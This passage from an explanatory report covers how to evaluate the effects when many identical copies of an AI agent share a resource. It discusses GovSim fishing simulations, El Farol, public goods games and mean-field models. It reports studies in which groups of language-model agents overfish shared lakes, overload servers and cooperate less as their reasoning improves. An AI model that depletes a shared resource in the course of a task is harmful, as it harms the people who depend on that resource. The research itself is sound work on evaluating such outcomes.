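The economist W. Brian Arthur described the classic example in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. They can't talk to each other and know only past attendance. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go. In Arthur's computer experiments, each agent got its own random handful of forecasting rules, and attendance settled around an average of 60. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents had the same rules.

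Suppose 100 identical copies each predict that attendance will be the same as last week. After a week with 35 visitors, they all go. The next week they all expect 100 visitors and stay home, and the week after that they all go again. Attendance averages 50, which would be comfortable, but the bar is always either packed or empty.

Copies can avoid this if each has different information to act on, such as its own number. On the lake, the shared policy could have the five boats take turns in number order, each catching 50 tons in its month and nothing in the next four. With five different numbers, the fleet catches 50 tons a month, the lake always refills, and the year's total is 600 tons. But if the developer loads the same settings file five times, every boat is number 1, and together they empty the lake in the first month. Gallego's programs receive each agent's number as an input, which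 lets one program assign some agents to clean and others to harvest. A good result for such a program is poor evidence about a deployment in which the copies have no numbers.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this difference in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Nine copies of a language-model agent each had one job left and one round in which to send it to either of two servers. One server could handle six jobs and the other two, so the best split would complete eight. Every prompt contained a random number with no instructions for using it. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others they saw different ones, but each prompt appeared equally often in both conditions. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, groups completed 7.25 jobs on average when the numbers differed and 5.12 when they matched. The share of requests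 going to the larger server was almost the same in both cases (158 and 160 out of 216), so a developer who looked only at that share would have missed the difference in completed jobs. Different numbers didn't help Claude Haiku 5.5, which sent every job to the larger server in all conditions.

Even the way an input is presented can determine whether copies synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), agents moved around a circle after reading a description of where the others were. Groups of GPT agents aligned when the description was a numerical summary but not when it was a histogram. Groups of Claude agents showed the reverse when the agents influenced one another more strongly. A simulator that gives copies numerical summaries may therefore mislead a developer whose deployed agents will read the same information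 in another form.

Chance can also lead copies to act differently. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used a version of El Farol with three or four agents and one or two places. If each agent goes with a probability equal to places divided by agents, too many go in roughly 26% to 31% of rounds, depending on the numbers. When language-model agents reasoned from the attendance history, too many went in 54% of rounds for smaller models and 73% for larger ones, although the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. Whether identical agents overload a resource can depend on how they choose. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents competed for a scarce resource. Of five kinds of population, identical agents flipping independent coins overloaded it least, and identical agents that adapted to past results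 overloaded it most. However, Johnson gave the coin-flippers an advantage by setting their odds to match the capacity.

A randomized policy only works if each copy makes its own random choice. If three agents each have a one-in-three chance of going to a single available place, exactly one goes in 44% of rounds. If the simulator gives all three the same seed, they all go in a third of rounds and all stay home in the rest, so exactly one never goes. This would make a reasonable policy look bad. The opposite error is to give simulated copies separate seeds and separate news when a single news alert could trigger all the deployed copies at once.

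### Letting other people react

Most simulations need a rule for how the people and systems that don't run the policy behave. The easiest rule is to assume they keep acting as they did in past data. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas objected to economic forecasts that made this assumption, because people change their behavior when economic policy changes, so patterns from before the change may not hold after it. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

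In the lake example, one adopter did no harm while the other four boats kept taking 8 tons each. But if their owners notice the bigger catch and each take 9, the total rises to 51 tons a month, one more than the lake can replace. The stock falls slowly at first, from 100 tons to 98, 94 and 86, then to 70 and 38, and the boats empty the lake in month six. The year's catch is 293 tons, compared with 564 in the simulation with fixed neighbors.

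People's reactions can also soften the harm. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 20 commuters choose daily between two identical roads that slow down as they fill. A daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers might switch to it. Groups of people took the named road about half the time, which kept the roads balanced. The agents, all based on one GPT model, almost never took it, so they crowded onto the other road.

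Ezaki and colleagues then put 15 agents and 5 people on the same roads. If the people had behaved as they did in all-human groups, traffic would have split about 85 to 15, and the average trip would have taken about 80 minutes. The actual split was about 76 to 24, and trips averaged 71 minutes, because the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. They took it 62% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% of the time in rounds 31 to 40, so a simulation based on their first few choices would have missed most of the change. With 20 agents and no people, trips took about 96 minutes, so people's adaptation can protect a shared resource only if there are enough of them.

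To model these reactions, the developer has to guess how quickly neighbors copy a fisher who catches more, or how quickly drivers change roads. It makes sense to run the simulation both with and without the reactions. If universal adoption does harm in only one of the two runs, the conclusion depends on what the developer assumed about how people react.

### Rare harm

If harm occurs in a fraction q of rollouts, the chance of seeing none in R independent rollouts is (1 − q)^R. A developer needs about 3/q rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, or about 3,000 if it occurs once in a thousand rollouts. Gallego used five seeds for each evaluation, and five rollouts would miss a one-in-ten harm 59% of the time. Willis and colleagues made 200 draws for each mix of strategies, which would miss a one-in-a-thousand harm 82% of the time. Neither study set out to find rare disasters,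 and both sample sizes are reasonable for comparing averages.

Measuring how often a harm occurs takes more rollouts than seeing it once. Estimating its probability per rollout, q, with a typical error of a tenth of q takes about 100/q rollouts, or 100,000 for a harm that occurs in one rollout in a thousand.

A few bad runs can also determine the average. In Cleanup, the first drafts of the programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for Gallego earned an average of −1.01 units per step over 15 runs, but individual runs ranged from −7.90 to 0.93. Someone who saw only the better runs would have concluded that the programs worked.

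A developer who knows what triggers the harm needs far fewer rollouts. Say a query service fails only when a news alert makes every copy send a query, and this happens on one day in a thousand. The developer can simulate 500 days with an alert and 500 without, then weight the two averages by 0.001 and 0.999. This measures the damage on alert days well, but it can't reveal a trigger that nobody thought of.

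### The cost of simulating everyone

The amount of computation in each step of a rollout depends on how the agents affect each other. If 5,000 delivery robots can block one another in corridors, a simple simulator has to check every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs. For N robots there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the computation is of order N², and doubling the number of robots roughly quadruples it. Programmers can often reduce it by checking only robots that are close together. Copies that affect each other only through a total or an average need much less computation. For the lake or the query service, the simulator computes each copy's action, adds the actions up and updates one number, which takes computation of order N.

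The simulation repeats these computations at every step of every rollout. Simulating 5,000 copies for 60 minutes, with one decision a minute, in 3,000 rollouts takes 900 million decisions. That is manageable if a short program makes each decision, but usually too expensive if each one requires a call to a language model, as in many simulations with language-model agents. The main road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues needed 118,000 model decisions for 40 runs of just 50 agents.

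Willis and colleagues reduced the number of model calls by asking the model for each strategy once and having it turn the strategy into code. A 20-round game with 256 players involves 5,120 decisions, so 200 games for a single mix of strategies involve about a million. Running code for these decisions takes very little compute, and writing all 1,024 strategies for one model and game takes only about 2,000 calls. However, the simulation then tests programs that the model wrote in advance, and the model might act differently if it made each choice itself.

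Simulating a smaller group also takes less compute, but it can hide the problem. In a game where players harvest a shared resource, Willis and colleagues found that strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded players. Groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare, even when every player had been told to favor the group. Shrinking the limit in proportion to the number of copies doesn't solve this either. The query service practically never fails when each of the 5,000 copies has a one-in-ten chance of sending a query. With 50 copies and a limit of 10, it fails in about one minute in a hundred, because random variation is relatively larger in a small group.

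In *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Carmona and Laurière (2026) observe that a model that tracks many agents directly can quickly become too large to compute. When no single copy has much effect on the others, they replace the population with one representative agent that responds to the distribution of all the rest, so the size of the calculation no longer grows with the number of agents.

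## Simulations with language-model agents

Replacing a population with one representative agent requires knowing how that agent responds to the others. Nobody can write this response down in advance for a language-model agent, because it depends on all the text the model reads. Researchers therefore put several copies of a model into a simulated world and record what the copies do.

### How the copies are set up

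GovSim, the source of the lake with five boats, is the best-known simulation of this kind. One language model makes the decisions for all five agents, and the copies differ only in the text they receive. Each agent's prompt contains the rules of the lake, a name such as John or Kate, and the agent's memories. Every month, the program prompts the model once per agent for the number of tons to catch. After a group chat, each agent writes notes on what to remember, which are added to its prompt for the next month.

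The policy π is therefore the model, its instructions and the program that manages its memory. Changing any of these changes the policy being tested. In the first month, the five prompts are the same apart from the names, so the copies start out nearly alike and diverge only as their memories do.

These simulations are expensive for their size. Piatti and colleagues estimated that a 12-month simulation of five agents with GPT-4o cost about $5 at April 2024 prices. At that rate, the 3,000 runs needed for a good chance of seeing a harm that occurs in one run in a thousand would have cost about $15,000.

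### Which models kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in three scenarios: the fishing lake, a pasture where shepherds graze their flocks, and a river that factory owners pollute. All three resources follow the same growth rule. They ran each model five times per scenario and counted a run as a success if the resource lasted all 12 months.

GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are poor evidence about current ones.

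Results also differed widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o preserved the lake in all five runs but succeeded in only three of the other ten. GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in every run but lost the pasture after two months each time, although the arithmetic is the same in both scenarios. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because the agents only have to keep track of fish, while the pasture requires them to track both grass and sheep.

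When the researchers removed the monthly discussion for four of the more successful models, agents overused the resource by 22% more. Copies of a commercial agent usually work for different users and have no group chat, so the version without discussion is closer to their situation.

### Telling agents what happens if everyone does it

Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the moral psychology experiments about fishing hooks. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Average survival rose by about four months.

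The sentence gave the agents the amount, 10 tons each when the lake is full, so they only had to act on it and didn't have to work out what would happen if everyone did the same. The test also didn't include a version that gave the number without mentioning everyone else, so we can't tell whether the agents were universalizing or just following a recommended catch.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario, with three runs per setup for the models from the original study, and found similar results. With the added sentence, GPT-3.5 went from surviving one month to all 12, and two Llama 3 models went from two months to 12. Mistral-7B improved from one month to 6.7, and two Llama 2 models still lost the lake in the first month. With only three runs, though, a model that saves the lake just 37% of the time would still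 succeed in all three about one time in twenty.

The catches in the reproduction suggest that agents used the number as a target. With the sentence, the lake lasted 12 months instead of one for GPT-4o-mini, a model that Curvo and colleagues added. Its boats caught an average of 120 tons each over the year, which is exactly what they would get by taking 10 tons every month. GPT-4o had already preserved the lake without the sentence, but it fished too little. Its catch rose from 71 to 116 tons per boat when the sentence was included.

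In a separate skill test, Piatti and colleagues measured more directly whether a model can work out what happens if every agent acts alike. They gave each model 150 problems in which it had to calculate the sustainable catch, assuming all agents harvest equally. Scores on this test accounted for 76% of the variation in survival time between models (R² = 0.76). This doesn't prove that the calculation saved the resource, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Scores on a test of the simulation's basic rules also correlated with survival time (R² = 0.69).

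### From one copy to five

Curvo and colleagues also mixed two models in one fleet to see whether a stronger model would influence a weaker one. If we treat GPT-4o-mini as the policy under test and a fleet run entirely by DeepSeek-V3 as the baseline, their results show how outcomes change with the number of agents that adopt the policy.

| Boats run by GPT-4o-mini | Boats run by DeepSeek-V3 | Average survival (months) | Average catch per boat (tons) |
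|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

A developer who tested one copy would have seen the lake last the whole year, with a catch about a fifth below the baseline, but with five copies the lake was empty after a month.

Most of the difference comes from the first month. Five GPT-4o-mini agents each took an equal share of all the fish, 20 tons, which emptied the lake. If one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. The agents can then talk, and in these runs the DeepSeek agents persuaded the GPT-4o-mini agent to cut its catch. If three agents take 20 tons each and two take 10, only 20 tons remain when the agents can first talk.

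The single copy also did well partly because of the other agents. When GPT-4-turbo ran the other four boats, one GPT-4o-mini boat was enough to make the lake collapse after 3.7 months on average. Testing one copy can therefore make a policy look safer than it is if the other agents correct mistakes well, because that correction disappears as more of them adopt the policy.

### Newer models and larger groups

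Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the lake simulation with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026. Rehm added a rule that each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Five agents need 35 tons a month, and a full lake can replace 50.

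In 21 of the 40 runs, the lake's fish lasted 12 months and no agents starved. GPT-5.4 Mini achieved this in all five of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. With Mistral Large 3, the fish lasted in every run, but some agents always starved because they caught too little.

The way groups failed had also changed. GovSim's original measure of overuse counts a catch only if one agent takes more than the sustainable amount for the whole group. Such catches were common among the 2024 models but made up about 1% of catches at most in Rehm's experiments. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 still exceeded the limit every month because five smaller catches added up to too much, so a check on individual catches would have missed nearly all of this overfishing.

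Rehm then let the agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs in which the lake lasted and nobody starved rose to 75%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five. The overall improvement is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, 2.5% of runs succeeded even with self-made rules.

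*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used larger groups and made the fish grow back by a random factor between one and three. No group of eight GPT-4o agents without a leader lasted all six rounds, and the average was 1.9 rounds. Groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents collapsed in the first round every time. GPT-4o had preserved the five-boat lake in every run of both earlier studies, but this paper changed both the group size and the growth rule, so we can't tell which one caused the failures.

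Letting the agents elect a leader, who proposed a fishing policy and led the discussion, raised survival time by 128.6% across all the models. Even when every agent ran on GPT-4o, the outcome depended heavily on the leader's prompt. Groups of eight lasted 5.8 rounds on average under a permanent leader prompted to favor the group, but 1.1 rounds under one prompted to favor beating the others.

Users may also change their instructions after release. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of higher earners. When the agents played in large groups, selfish instructions took over and welfare fell. A developer who tests only users' current instructions could therefore underestimate the eventual harm.

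### Whether better reasoning helps

In GovSim, the models that were better at calculating also preserved the resource for longer. But experiments with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, give some reason to doubt that the problem will fade as models improve.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Agents could choose between two common funds, one that allowed members to reward and punish each other and one that didn't. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its fund. The fund grew by 60%, and its members shared it equally. If all seven agents belonged to the same fund and contributed everything, each would receive 32 tokens. But an agent would get back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so it would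 always earn more by contributing nothing.

The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models, versions of OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that some models failed to help others even when they lost nothing by helping, and that more capable models sometimes cooperated less.

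But in Rehm's version of the lake that could not feed everyone, extended reasoning raised the share of successful runs from 2.5% to 27.5%. In all 11 successful runs with extended reasoning, the agents reduced the number of members so that the remaining fish would be enough.

The games' different incentives may explain part of the disagreement. In GovSim, the prompt tells agents to maximize their income over many months, and an agent that thinks ahead can predict that an empty lake would leave it with nothing. In the public goods game, careful reasoning leads a self-interested agent to contribute nothing. A model that reasons better may better predict what happens if every agent acts alike, but whether it then cooperates depends on its goal.

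### Biases that appear only in groups

Groups of identical models can also develop preferences that a test on one copy would miss. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each step, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

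With all four models tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. Groups of up to 200 agents did so too. Some letters won much more often than others, although by symmetry each should have had the same chance.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters. Agents with no memories showed no detectable preference, yet the groups still favored one letter. The preference came from how agents reacted to their experiences. In one case, agents that had failed to match twice chose M 85% of the time after a particular sequence of M and Q choices. When the researchers swapped the two letters throughout that sequence, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this build up because a letter that produces matches slightly more often appears in more agents' memories as a success.

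A developer who asked one fresh copy to choose would therefore have concluded that the model was neutral. Testing one copy can still work if the developer gives it the kinds of memories it would acquire in a group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how individual agents respond to their neighbors, used those measurements to predict how a behavior would spread through a network, and compared the prediction with full simulations. Such measurements can also go into the equations of a mean-field model.

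### Models that recognize the game

The naming game is well known in social science, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the rules and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repetition as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents may be reproducing published results rather than developing their own convention.

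*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the researchers who ran the naming experiment, argues that recognizing a game doesn't explain why groups favor particular letters or why the favorites differ between models. This is a good argument about the biases, since textbooks give no reason to prefer M to Q, but a weaker one about the convergence itself, which the models could predict if they recognized the game.

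The objection matters most to researchers who use language models to learn about people. A developer wants to know what copies of the model will do, so cooperation still counts if it comes from having read about the tragedy of the commons. But a deployed agent may not recognize that it is in such a situation. An agent that sends a database query sees a user's question and a search tool, with no mention of a shared limit or other agents. A model that shows restraint in a lake scenario resembling a famous example could still overload the database.

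### How much the wording matters

Curvo and colleagues tested whether restraint carries over to an unfamiliar story. They kept GovSim's mathematics but replaced the lake with a shared house where trash builds up and residents have to remove it. Of the 11 models tested in both versions, three lasted the full 12 months in every run on the lake, and eight did so in the house. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did on the lake. Evidently, some models that fail on the lake can manage the same equations when the story is about household chores.

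A single sentence in the prompt can matter even more. In one of Rehm's tests, agents at a lake that couldn't feed everyone voted on a law that would remove them from it. They voted for their own removal 91% of the time when the prompt mentioned their duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time when they were told to act in their own interest.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should vary more design choices before making stronger claims. They ask for the most thorough checks when a simulation guides policy. A decision to release an agent to millions of users deserves at least as much care. The developer should start with the exact prompt the agent will use, then vary the wording, the memory and the number of agents. If universal adoption does harm under some reasonable variations,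 the developer should report the range of results instead of an average.

### Comparisons with people

In an estimate of universal adoption, language models can stand for copies of the agent or for the people who share the resource and react to the agents. They don't need to resemble humans when they stand for the agent, but when they stand for people, the estimate's accuracy is limited by how closely they behave like those people.

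*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with people from an earlier experiment, in which hundreds of participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. In each round, a player either cooperates with all neighbors or defects against all of them. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, and players earn nothing otherwise. The researchers had nine models play the same game and studied the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4.

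Cooperation among the Llama agents fell at first and then leveled off, as it did among the people. On a grid where each player had four neighbors, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and the agents 29%. Individual cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbors' choices in the previous round. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some of the patterns closer to the human data but did not correct this difference.

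The agreement on the average is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the model for matching it. The mismatch in responses is a bigger problem for estimating universal adoption, because the simulated people must react realistically to a crowd of agents that behaves unlike anything in the human data. A model could match how people fish today and still be wrong about what they would do if agents ran half the boats.

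The equivalent check for AI copies would compare a simulation with logs from a real deployment. The GovSim studies don't include such a comparison, so we can't tell from them how closely agents' behavior on a simulated lake matches their behavior in deployment.

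## Replacing the population with its distribution: mean-field models

The mean-field approximation comes from physics, where it simplifies systems with huge numbers of interacting parts. In a magnet, each atom acts roughly like a tiny compass needle that pulls on the others, and nobody can calculate every pull between billions of needles. The approximation replaces all these pulls with their average, so each needle responds to a single number, which in turn depends on how the needles respond. Mathematicians brought the idea into game theory in 2006 and 2007 by treating a very large number of players as a probability distribution (Shao, Shen and Laurière, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*).

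*Mean-field models* suit copies of an agent that share a server, because what happens to one copy usually depends on how many others are using the server, not on which ones. The model therefore tracks the *population distribution* μ, the share of copies in each possible state.

### The forward equation

Let μ_h(s) be the share of instances in state s at step h. If every instance follows the policy π, the shares one step later are

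μ_{h+1}(s') = Σ μ_h(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s, a, μ_h),

where the sum runs over all states s and all actions a.

The left side is the share of instances that will be in state s' at the next step. The right side adds up one term for every state s and action a. Each term multiplies μ_h(s), the share of instances now in s, by π(a|s), the chance that the policy picks a in s, and by P(s'|s, a, μ_h), the chance that an instance taking a in s ends up in s'. P depends on μ_h because other instances affect what an action achieves. For example, a query that an idle server would answer may fail when half of all instances are already waiting.

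The equation contains no randomness, even though the policy and P may involve chance. In a very large population, if each copy has a one-in-ten chance of an outcome, about 10% of the copies will have that outcome. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaping Large Population Agent Behaviors Through Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* that the shares in a finite population are random and their probabilities take a lot of computation to find, while an infinite population that shares one policy follows a single predictable path. Using that path for a finite population introduces an error that depends on N and on whether the copies share random influences.

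To estimate universal adoption, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. List the possible states and choose the starting distribution μ_0.
2. Apply the forward equation with π, one step at a time, up to the horizon.
3. At each step, use μ_h to compute the average reward per instance and the effects on everyone else.
4. Do the same for the baseline world and subtract.

With 10 states and 3 actions, each step sums 300 terms, whether there are five thousand copies or five million. The program can store the number of fish in a lake, which isn't part of any one boat's state, as an extra variable and update it from the average catch.

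### A service that can answer a quarter of the copies

Suppose a service can answer requests from at most 25% of the instances in each step. Every instance is either free or waiting for an answer. In each step, the service first answers as many waiting instances as it can, picking them at random. Waiting instances that don't get an answer keep waiting and try again. All the others, including those just answered, then send a new request with probability p. The policy is the choice of p.

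Let w_h be the share waiting at step h, and let q be the chance that a waiting instance gets an answer. If w_h is at most 0.25, q is 1. Otherwise, q is 0.25/w_h. The forward equation for the waiting share is then

w_{h+1} = (1 − w_h) p + w_h [(1 − q) + q p].

The first term counts free instances that send a request. The second counts waiting instances that either get no answer or get one and immediately send another request.

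Suppose all instances start out free. With p = 0.2, 20% of them are waiting at every step, and the service answers them all. With p = 0.4, 40% are waiting after the first step. The service answers 25% of all instances, which leaves 15% waiting, and 40% of the other 85% send new requests, so the waiting share rises to 15% + 34% = 49%. It then rises to 54.4% and settles at 62.5%, where the service answers 25% of instances per step and an equal number send new requests. At that point, 60% of attempts fail.

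Only 37.5% of attempts fail in the first step that has any requests, so a short simulation would underestimate the problem. A test on one copy would miss it however long the test lasted, because the service answers every request when one instance uses p = 0.4 and all the others use 0.2.

The result also depends on what the developer measures. When every instance switches from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of instances that get an answer in each step rises from 20% to 25%, so a developer who counts only answers would see an improvement. But if an answer adds 1 to the reward and each failed attempt subtracts 0.2, the average reward per instance falls from 0.20 to 0.25 − 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.175.

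### Mean-field control and mean-field games

Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, write J(π; η) for the reward of one agent that follows policy π while the rest of the population follows η. The long-run rewards per step for the invented service are as follows:

| This instance's p | Everyone else's p | Attempts that fail | Reward of this instance |
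|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0% | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.175 |

*Mean-field control* is the search for the policy with the highest J(π; π). Changing the policy changes what every instance does, and therefore the whole distribution. Of the two policies in the table, the solution is p = 0.2. In a *mean-field game*, each instance treats the distribution as fixed and chooses its own best reply to it. The solution is an equilibrium, a policy that is a best reply to the distribution it produces when every instance follows it. Here the equilibrium is p = 0.4, because 0.4 earns a single instance more whatever the others do.

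Universal adoption fits mean-field control, because a developer who releases a new policy changes all the copies at once. To judge an existing policy π, the developer only needs to compute J(π; π) and subtract the baseline world's J(b; b). To solve the full control problem, the developer must also search for the best policy.

Solving the game instead of the control problem by mistake can lead to a much worse policy. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, the control solution is p = 0.25, which uses the service fully without any failures and earns 0.25 per instance. In the game, an attempt still earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.10 on average when three quarters of attempts fail, so the best reply is always p = 1. Every instance then waits all the time, and the reward falls to 0.10. This may predict well what thousands of independent, selfish users would do, but it is a bad policy for a developer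 who controls all the copies.

A side-effect penalty based on the mean-field game would fail in the same way as the one-copy test. No single instance changes the distribution, so the penalty would be zero for every policy.

The two solutions also require different computations. Guan and colleagues solve a game by alternating between two operations. One takes a policy and returns the distribution it produces, and the other takes a distribution and returns the best policy against it. Universal adoption needs only the first. The second can prevent the procedure from settling, because a small change in the distribution may completely change the best policy. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a mean-field game can be as hard as finding one in a general game with many different players. A developer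 who evaluates one given policy avoids this difficulty because they only need to apply the forward equation up to the horizon.

#### People and rival developers

Games are still useful for modeling the people who share a resource with the copies. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) applies both mean-field games and mean-field control to a fishery. In the game, each fisher has a negligible effect on the stock, so together they overfish it. Real communities often avoid this outcome, so the paper also models people who are partly selfish, using a number λ that ranges from 0 (control) to 1 (the game). Another model mixes cooperative and selfish people in one population. A developer could adapt the mixed model by treating the copies as the cooperative group and the people around them as the selfish one, though people may respond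 less predictably than the model assumes.

Several companies may also release agents that use the same service. Shao and colleagues study large coalitions in which a central player chooses one policy for all members. The central player solves a control problem for its own coalition, while the coalitions play a game against each other. If each central player is a developer, this model can represent two companies whose agents overload the service together, even though neither company's agents would overload it alone.

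### One algorithm that can reach either answer

In *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020) showed that mean field game and mean field control problems are close enough that one algorithm can solve either, depending on the ratio of two learning rates.

The algorithm keeps two estimates. One is the distribution μ. The other is a table Q, in which Q(s, a) estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm corrects both:

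μ(s) ← μ(s) + ρ_μ [1 if the agent is in s, otherwise 0, − μ(s)],

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ρ_Q [cost + γ min Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)].

The first line moves the estimated distribution toward the state the agent is in. This works because, if everyone follows the same policy, the states one agent visits over time show how the population is distributed. The second line moves the table toward the cost just observed plus γ times the lowest estimated cost from the next state s', where γ is below 1 so that later costs count less. The learning rates ρ_μ and ρ_Q set the size of each correction.

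If ρ_μ is much smaller than ρ_Q, the distribution barely changes while the agent learns its best reply, so the algorithm approaches the solution of the game. If ρ_μ is much larger, the distribution adjusts to each change of policy before the table changes much. The agent then learns the costs of a policy that everyone follows, and the algorithm approaches the solution of the control problem.

Angiuli and colleagues tested this on a problem with a known exact solution. Agents move along a line and are penalized for moving fast, for being far from position 0.6, and for being far from 1.5 times the population's average position. Each agent also receives a penalty of five times the square of that average. No single agent can change the average, so agents in the game ignore this last penalty and end up at an average position of 0.8. The control solution includes it and brings the average to about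 0.05. Excluding the penalties for movement and for spread around the average, each agent's total penalty per unit of time is about 3.3 in the game and 0.16 under control.

Both rates shrank during training in proportion to 1/(1 + k)^ω, where k is the number of updates. With ω = 0.55 for the table and 0.85 for the distribution, the algorithm learned the game's solution. With 0.65 and 0.15, it learned the control solution, but the estimated distribution was so noisy that the researchers averaged it over the last 10,000 of 80,000 training episodes. A developer who used the wrong pair of values would get no error message and could end up with a plausible policy for the wrong problem.

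*Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics* (2021) extended the method to a finite horizon and to problems in which costs depend on the distribution of everyone's actions. *Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms* (2023) gave precise conditions under which the algorithm converges. It also clarified that control requires a separate estimate of the distribution for each combination of state and action, because the distribution would change if everyone took that action in that state.

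### Learning how the population affects each copy

The algorithm doesn't need a formula for P, but it needs an environment that returns the next state and cost for the *estimated* distribution. A live service can't do this because it responds to its actual load, so a lone test copy with p = 0.4 would still see no failures.

The alternative is to estimate P from logs and put the result into the forward equation. For the invented service, the developer would record how many instances were waiting at each step and what fraction of them got answers, which gives q as a function of the load. But if the logs come only from the period when everyone used p = 0.2, the developer can learn from them that q is 1 at a load of 20%, but nothing about a load of 40%. A model that extends this pattern would predict no failures at any load. Makkar and colleagues describe the general problem that developers can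 learn from logs how the system works only under the distributions that past policies produced, while a new policy produces a different one.

There may also be too many shares to estimate, but Makkar and colleagues point out that rewards and transitions often depend on just a few summary numbers. In their routing game, each traveler has one of 25 origin-destination pairs and chooses one of 16 routes, which makes 400 combinations, but delays depend only on how many travelers use each of 56 road segments. Their method learns such a summary from logs that combine one agent's history with samples of the rest of the population's behavior. With the same number of parameters and training budget, it predicted rewards better than models that didn't fully use this structure.

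For the invented service, it is enough to track the share of instances waiting. In other systems, the share taking an action may matter rather than the share in a state. Makkar and colleagues therefore let P depend on the joint distribution of states and actions, and the forward equation works the same way.

### When the instances are language models

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* notes that a language-model agent responds to a given prompt in the same way whether it is tested alone or is part of a population, while people may behave differently in a laboratory. Measurements on one copy can therefore be used directly in the forward equation.

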